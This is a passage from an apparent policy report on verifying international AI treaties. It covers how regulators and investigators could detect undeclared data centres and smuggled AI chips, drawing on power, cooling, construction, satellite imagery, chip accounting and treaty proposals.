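Outside estimates will usually come too late to affect training, because there is little to analyse until the developer releases the model. They could still be useful. A regulator that wants to stop a dangerous run needs to know how much compute the developer is using within weeks, but one that wants the developer to test its model properly has until the release. A fine can come years later and still deter other developers if the chance of getting caught is high enough.

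Confirming a violation also takes time after it is discovered. In Volkswagen's case it took 17 months, long enough for five training runs of 100 days each, and the delay ended only after a threat to block the company's next models. The European Commission could make a comparable threat, because it can ask a developer to restrict or withdraw a model and fine it for refusing.

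## Undeclared AI data centres and chips

An auditor can check a developer's job logs only if the regulator knows that the data centre exists. A state or company that hides the whole site avoids this check, but it has to hide the site's power supply, cooling, construction, chips and staff.

Few rules currently give anyone a reason to hide AI data centres or chips, because the EU and Californian laws apply to models rather than sites. Most plans for finding hidden sites therefore assume a future treaty, usually led by the United States and China. American export controls on AI chips are the main exception among current rules, and smugglers already evade them.

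### What a large site gives away

Researchers usually give a site's size in H100-equivalents, the number of H100 chips that would have the same computing power. Each sign of a hidden site has a rough parallel among the older cases:

| Sign | Closest earlier case | When it becomes hard to spot | What looks the same |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power | Iraq's Tarmiya plant | Below about 10,000 H100-equivalents | Cryptocurrency mines, smelters, paper mills |
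| Cooling | The Krasnoyarsk radar | Below about 10,000 H100-equivalents | Hospitals, hotels, supermarkets |
| Construction | Natanz | When the owner converts an existing building | Factories, mines, legal data centres |
| Chip purchases | Iraq's growth medium | No fixed size | Resellers, cloud companies, spare stock |
| Staff | Biopreparat | When few people know the site is undeclared | Ordinary computer maintenance |

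*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* estimates that 100,000 H100s need about 130 MW of power. Teague, Rajmohan and Muehlhaeuser (2026), in *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?*, estimate about 150 MW, of which the chips use only 70 MW. A power company would notice a customer this large, especially since its demand would hardly change between day and night, but it might not know what the customer was doing. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, note that the American government has identified 137 cryptocurrency mines with a combined capacity of 10,275 MW, an average of 75 MW. A site with 1,000 H100-equivalents needs only about 1 MW, about as much as a large hospital. If a site generates its own electricity, the power company may have no record of it.

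Cooling is easier to see from above. A site with 10,000 H100-equivalents gives off about 10 MW of heat, so it needs cooling towers or large chillers, but it fits in a building of about 2,000 square metres. Only 3% of American commercial buildings smaller than 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower, compared with 43% of larger ones, so a small building with a row of towers stands out. A site with 1,000 H100-equivalents can use the kind of chillers found on supermarkets, and one with 100 fits in a 12-metre container.

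The evidence for the 10,000 figure is thin. It comes mainly from a test of an image classifier built by the researcher Joshua Clymer, which found every data centre above 10 MW and missed all four below that size. Four misses are too few to establish the size below which detection fails, and Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that intelligence agencies may do better. But an owner trying to hide a site might defeat the classifier at larger sizes too.

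A new site is probably most conspicuous during construction, but construction attracts less attention where there is a lot of it. Tan, Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues (2026), in *We Visited China's Stargate in Inner Mongolia*, describe a zone with nearly 30,000 construction workers on 22 data-centre projects. One more project there would look ordinary. The first 120 MW of the campus they visited took no more than a year to build, so observers may not have long to notice a site under construction.

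Some people have suggested that a state could hide a data centre under the sea. Teague and colleagues find that satellites would probably miss its heat in most open coastal waters, but building it would require unusual ships and shipyards. Only about 60 ships in the world lay submarine cables, and perhaps half or fewer can lay the heavy power cables such a site would need.

Repairs would be another problem. When Meta trained a model on 16,384 H100s, it had 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days, or about one every three hours. At the same rate per chip, a cluster of 100,000 would have one about every half hour. Teague and colleagues conclude that a state would more likely choose an underground site or an ordinary-looking industrial building, where technicians can come and go.

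Those technicians could expose the site only if they knew it was undeclared. A technician who replaces faulty cables has no particular reason to know whether the owner has registered the building, just as most staff in the Soviet germ-weapons programme did not know its purpose.

### What outsiders learned about Horinger

Huawei's data centre at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, shows how much outsiders can learn about a large site without its owner's help. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) reconstructs its growth mainly from satellite images:

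| Date | What the images showed | Estimated H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|
| October 2023 | Workers clearing land | 0 |
| June 2025 | First building finished, cooling fans turning | 19,000 |
| May 2026 | Second building finished, fans turning, cars parked outside | 41,000 |
| August 2026 | Third building finished, fans turning | 81,000 |

In *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap*, Cottier and Bye (2026) estimated the site's power from its cooling equipment, then used the efficiency of Huawei's chips to convert power into computing capacity. They reduced the result because only about 76% of the racks in the area were reportedly occupied. They estimated 170 MW for computing equipment, a cost of $6.4 billion, and roughly 7% of the computing capacity of Colossus 2, SpaceX's data centre in Tennessee.

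Huawei's chips are less energy-efficient than Nvidia's. At Horinger's ratio of power to compute, the equivalent of 100,000 H100s would need about 210 MW. A Chinese project that relied on domestic chips would therefore be easier to spot than one with the same computing capacity that used smuggled American chips.

Twenty months passed between the land clearing and the opening of the first building. If observers had identified a forbidden site in that time, they could have reported it before any training began. But a developer that lies about a training run in an existing data centre may finish the run in 100 days.

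Huawei was not hiding Horinger, however. The work began with an official ceremony, and the local government later announced that one of the buildings had passed a completion check, so Epoch AI knew where to look and what the buildings were for. Even at visible sites, images can leave basic questions open, such as who owns the chips. Epoch AI's *VNET Bayin Ulanqab* (2026) describes a larger site in the same region, with an estimated 123,000 H100-equivalents, and says only that the chips "possibly" belong to ByteDance.

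### Counting chips

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* recommends concentrating on chips because buildings are hard to identify. Finding the large data centres may not be enough, since developers may be able to train one model across many small ones. Few companies can make advanced chips, so inspectors could count the chips where they are made. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes almost all advanced processors, and three firms make the high-speed memory that AI chips need.

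Inspectors could then draw up a balance for chips much like the one for Iraq's growth medium. Koopmanschap and Barten use Epoch AI's figures for the chips that exist already:

| | Million chips |
|---|---|
| Frontier AI chips worldwide | 20.2 |
| Traced to a particular company | 15.7 |
| Attributed to China, without a particular owner | 1.1 |
| Other owners, some of them unknown | 3.4 |

About 78% of the chips therefore have a known owner, but knowing who owns a chip doesn't reveal where it is. The large data centres that Epoch AI has identified hold only 15% of the total. Koopmanschap and Barten think investigators could trace much of the remainder, leaving roughly a million chips unaccounted for, enough for ten sites of 100,000 chips each.

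A state could immediately let inspectors count its chips and put cameras in its data centres. Chips could also help prove their own location by replying to servers in known places. No signal travels faster than light, so a chip that answers within a thousandth of a second must be within 150 km of the server. Each chip would sign its replies with a secret digital key, but anyone who extracted the key could make the chip appear to be elsewhere. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* estimates that most of the methods it reviews need years of research first, but it rates intelligence from human sources as highly feasible within a year.

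### How smuggled chips come to light

The United States restricts exports of advanced AI chips to China, and smuggling around these controls provides the best available evidence on how people find hidden chips. Grunewald and Fist estimate that smugglers may have brought between 10,000 and several hundred thousand chips into China in 2024, according to *New Paper Warns AI Chip Smuggling to China May Undermine U.S. National Security Interests* (2025) from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank. The width of this range shows how little outsiders know about the trade. Epoch AI later reached a somewhat higher figure, partly from indictments and news investigations.

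Reporters uncovered many of the known deals by talking to Chinese dealers, some of whom said restricted chips were easy to get. CNAS (2025) describes a $120 million order for servers containing 2,400 H100s. It also mentions that the Singapore authorities arrested three people on suspicion of diverting servers worth $390 million.

C4ADS (2026), a research group that investigates illicit networks, used trade records to find 50 shipments of restricted Nvidia chips that traders had diverted to Hong Kong and China between 2023 and 2025. It published its findings in September 2026, at least eight months after the last shipment and up to three years and eight months after the first. Some of the shipments may have been discovered sooner, since an official or a reporter may have known about them before C4ADS published.

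The 50 shipments were worth about $13.4 million. At $50,000 a chip, the price implied by the $120 million order, that would buy about 270 chips, less than 3% of the lowest estimate for 2024. Trade records can prove that smuggling happens, but these exposed very little of it.

They may work better for a single large buyer. C4ADS reports that Megaspeed, a Singapore company, imported $4.6 billion of Nvidia hardware between 2022 and 2025 and has owners who may have ties to China. According to Epoch AI, Bloomberg found a gap between the chips Megaspeed had imported and those it had installed. The gap gives investigators something specific to look into, but it does not prove smuggling, because chips stored in a warehouse would also produce it. *AML for AI as a verification mechanism* proposes combining procurement data with other public records to search for such discrepancies systematically, as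 banks do to detect money laundering.

Most of the smuggling evidence concerns private traders evading another country's export rules. A government that hid chips on its own territory could control the customs records and the local press. But a treaty would give investigators more staff and access. Detection rates could therefore be higher or lower than for today's smuggling.

### Several ways to catch one site

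Baker and colleagues propose six approaches, each meant to provide meaningful evidence by itself, with satellite images only as a supplement. For hidden sites, the three that rely on people (whistleblower programmes, interviews and national intelligence) matter most, because a monitoring device on a known chip can't reveal an undiscovered one. If each of the three had an independent 50% chance of exposing a site, the site would have a 12.5% chance of escaping them all. But all three depend partly on the same insiders, so a state could weaken them together by keeping its staff loyal or keeping them from meeting foreigners. This would affect message interception and hacking less, which is one reason to fund intelligence that does not rely on informants.

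The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which wants governments to halt the development of superintelligent AI, has drafted a treaty that would combine these methods with very low limits. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) would ban training above 10^24 FLOP and require approval and monitoring above 10^22. Any cluster with more than 16 H100-equivalents, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to be in a monitored facility.

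The limit is so low because small clusters could be combined. At 40% utilisation, 16 H100s would need about 18 days to reach 10^22 FLOP and five years to reach 10^24, so a single unregistered cluster couldn't break the ban in a useful time. But 100 such clusters would reach 10^24 in 18 days if they could work together without losing efficiency.

The draft already prohibited this, because it counted chips networked for the same task as one cluster. But inspectors who found one small cluster might not be able to show that it belonged to a network. MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* (2026) reviews experiments on training over slow connections and presents a simulator built to extrapolate them to larger networks.

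As a result, MIRI changed the registration rule in April 2026 to also cover any cluster with more than 1,280 GB of fast memory, the amount in 16 H100s. Newer chips often have more memory for the same computing speed, so the rule allows fewer of them in an unregistered cluster. For example, an H200 is about as fast as an H100 but has 141 GB of memory rather than 80, so the limit falls from 16 chips to nine. MIRI calculates that secret distributed training would cost nearly twice as much under the new rule and need five times as many clusters. These figures depend on a simulation of networks larger than any researchers have tested.

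### The AI Futures Project's estimate

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group led by Daniel Kokotajlo, published a scenario in July 2026 in which the United States and China agree to control AI development together. The two governments trace existing chips through customer records, move them to approved data centres and let each other's auditors inspect them. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), a post by a writer who contributed to the scenario, says the group expects the governments to locate 98.5% of existing chips.

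The group first models how much computing China could set aside for a covert project before the deal. It estimates that a competent effort starting a year in advance could secure between 0.1% and 1.4% of the world's AI computing (80% confidence interval) without giving the United States unambiguous evidence. This assumes the United States also carries out its side of the plan competently. In the scenario, the world has about 200 million H100-equivalents at the start of 2029, so the hidden share would be between 200,000 and 2.8 million.

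In one branch of the scenario, the hidden project has about 500,000 H100-equivalents, while legal projects devote roughly 100 million to AI research. The group estimates that with so much less computing power, the hidden project would need more than a decade to gain a decisive military advantage.

That decade is how long the project would take to become decisive, not how long it would take others to find it. Governments in the scenario are confident by 2040 that no hidden project exists, which suggests that the search could take years. Scher and colleagues are more optimistic about big sites. They expect those above 100,000 H100-equivalents to be hard to hide and think investigators would find large ones within days or weeks. But this assumes that intelligence agencies and local police are both searching, and the police would not be looking for a site that the host government owned.

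The 98.5% figure is far above what outsiders have achieved so far, though governments could demand records that Epoch AI can't see. It would also be hard to check. The remaining 1.5% of today's 20.2 million chips is about 300,000. If investigators knew total production only to within 2%, they could be off by about 400,000 chips, so they could not tell from the balance whether anyone was hiding 300,000. Nuclear inspectors have the same problem with large stocks of plutonium.

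Friedman, in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, disputes supporters' claim that the arrangement would be "trustless". Each side would still have to trust the other's initial declaration, the inspectors and the monitoring equipment, much of which does not exist yet. He also argues that monitoring can reveal a violation but can't give a state a reason to stay in the agreement. The first objection is serious for the 98.5% estimate, because a state hiding chips would leave them out of its initial declaration. The second concerns whether the agreement would last, and would apply even if inspectors found every chip.

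### Smaller sites and better algorithms

Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that investigators could find most sites of about 10,000 H100-equivalents or more if nobody tried to hide them. They can't rule out deliberately hidden sites of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents. But MIRI thinks it highly unlikely that even a network of much smaller clusters would stay secret, because the network would need tens of thousands of clusters and technicians would have to visit each one.

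Both could be right, because one small cluster may be almost impossible to find, while a network of thousands of clusters gives investigators many chances. The arithmetic is the same as for people who might leak a secret. If each cluster had a one-in-1,000 chance of being discovered per year, the chance that somebody would find at least one within a year would be 63% with 1,000 clusters, and discovery would be almost certain with 10,000.

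Finding one cluster doesn't necessarily expose the others. The owner could claim it was an isolated breach, and each technician might know about only a few sites. Inspectors would need payment records, network traffic or a witness to connect the clusters. MIRI's argument is therefore stronger for finding the first cluster than for exposing the whole operation.

Better algorithms reduce the number of chips a project needs. If the compute required for a given ability falls by two-thirds each year, as in the estimates Seferis and Fist cite, a job that needs 100,000 chips today would need about 11,000 in two years and 3,700 in three. The number would fall below the 10,000 mark after about two years and one month. More powerful chips would shrink the site further.

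A treaty could slow this trend by restricting research, but research is even harder to monitor than training. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) notes that chips and data centres are the only inputs with a notable physical footprint, and that AI research needs relatively few chips. A small secret team might therefore improve its algorithms without building anything visible to satellites.

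How much a hidden cluster matters also depends on whether other projects keep advancing. In the AI Futures scenario, legal projects do, so a secret project with a fraction of their compute falls behind. Under MIRI's proposed halt, nobody else would be advancing, so the same cluster could eventually put its owner ahead. MIRI's plan therefore needs better detection than the AI Futures plan, which is a good reason for its much lower limits.

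Tracking chips from the factory is less vulnerable to better algorithms, because inspectors can record each chip before anyone can hide it. If they tracked all new production, a state's only untracked chips would be those it already had. Koopmanschap and Barten expect secret factories for advanced chips to remain infeasible in the coming years. But tracking doesn't cover chips sold before it began, so each year of delay adds to the stock that investigators would later have to find.
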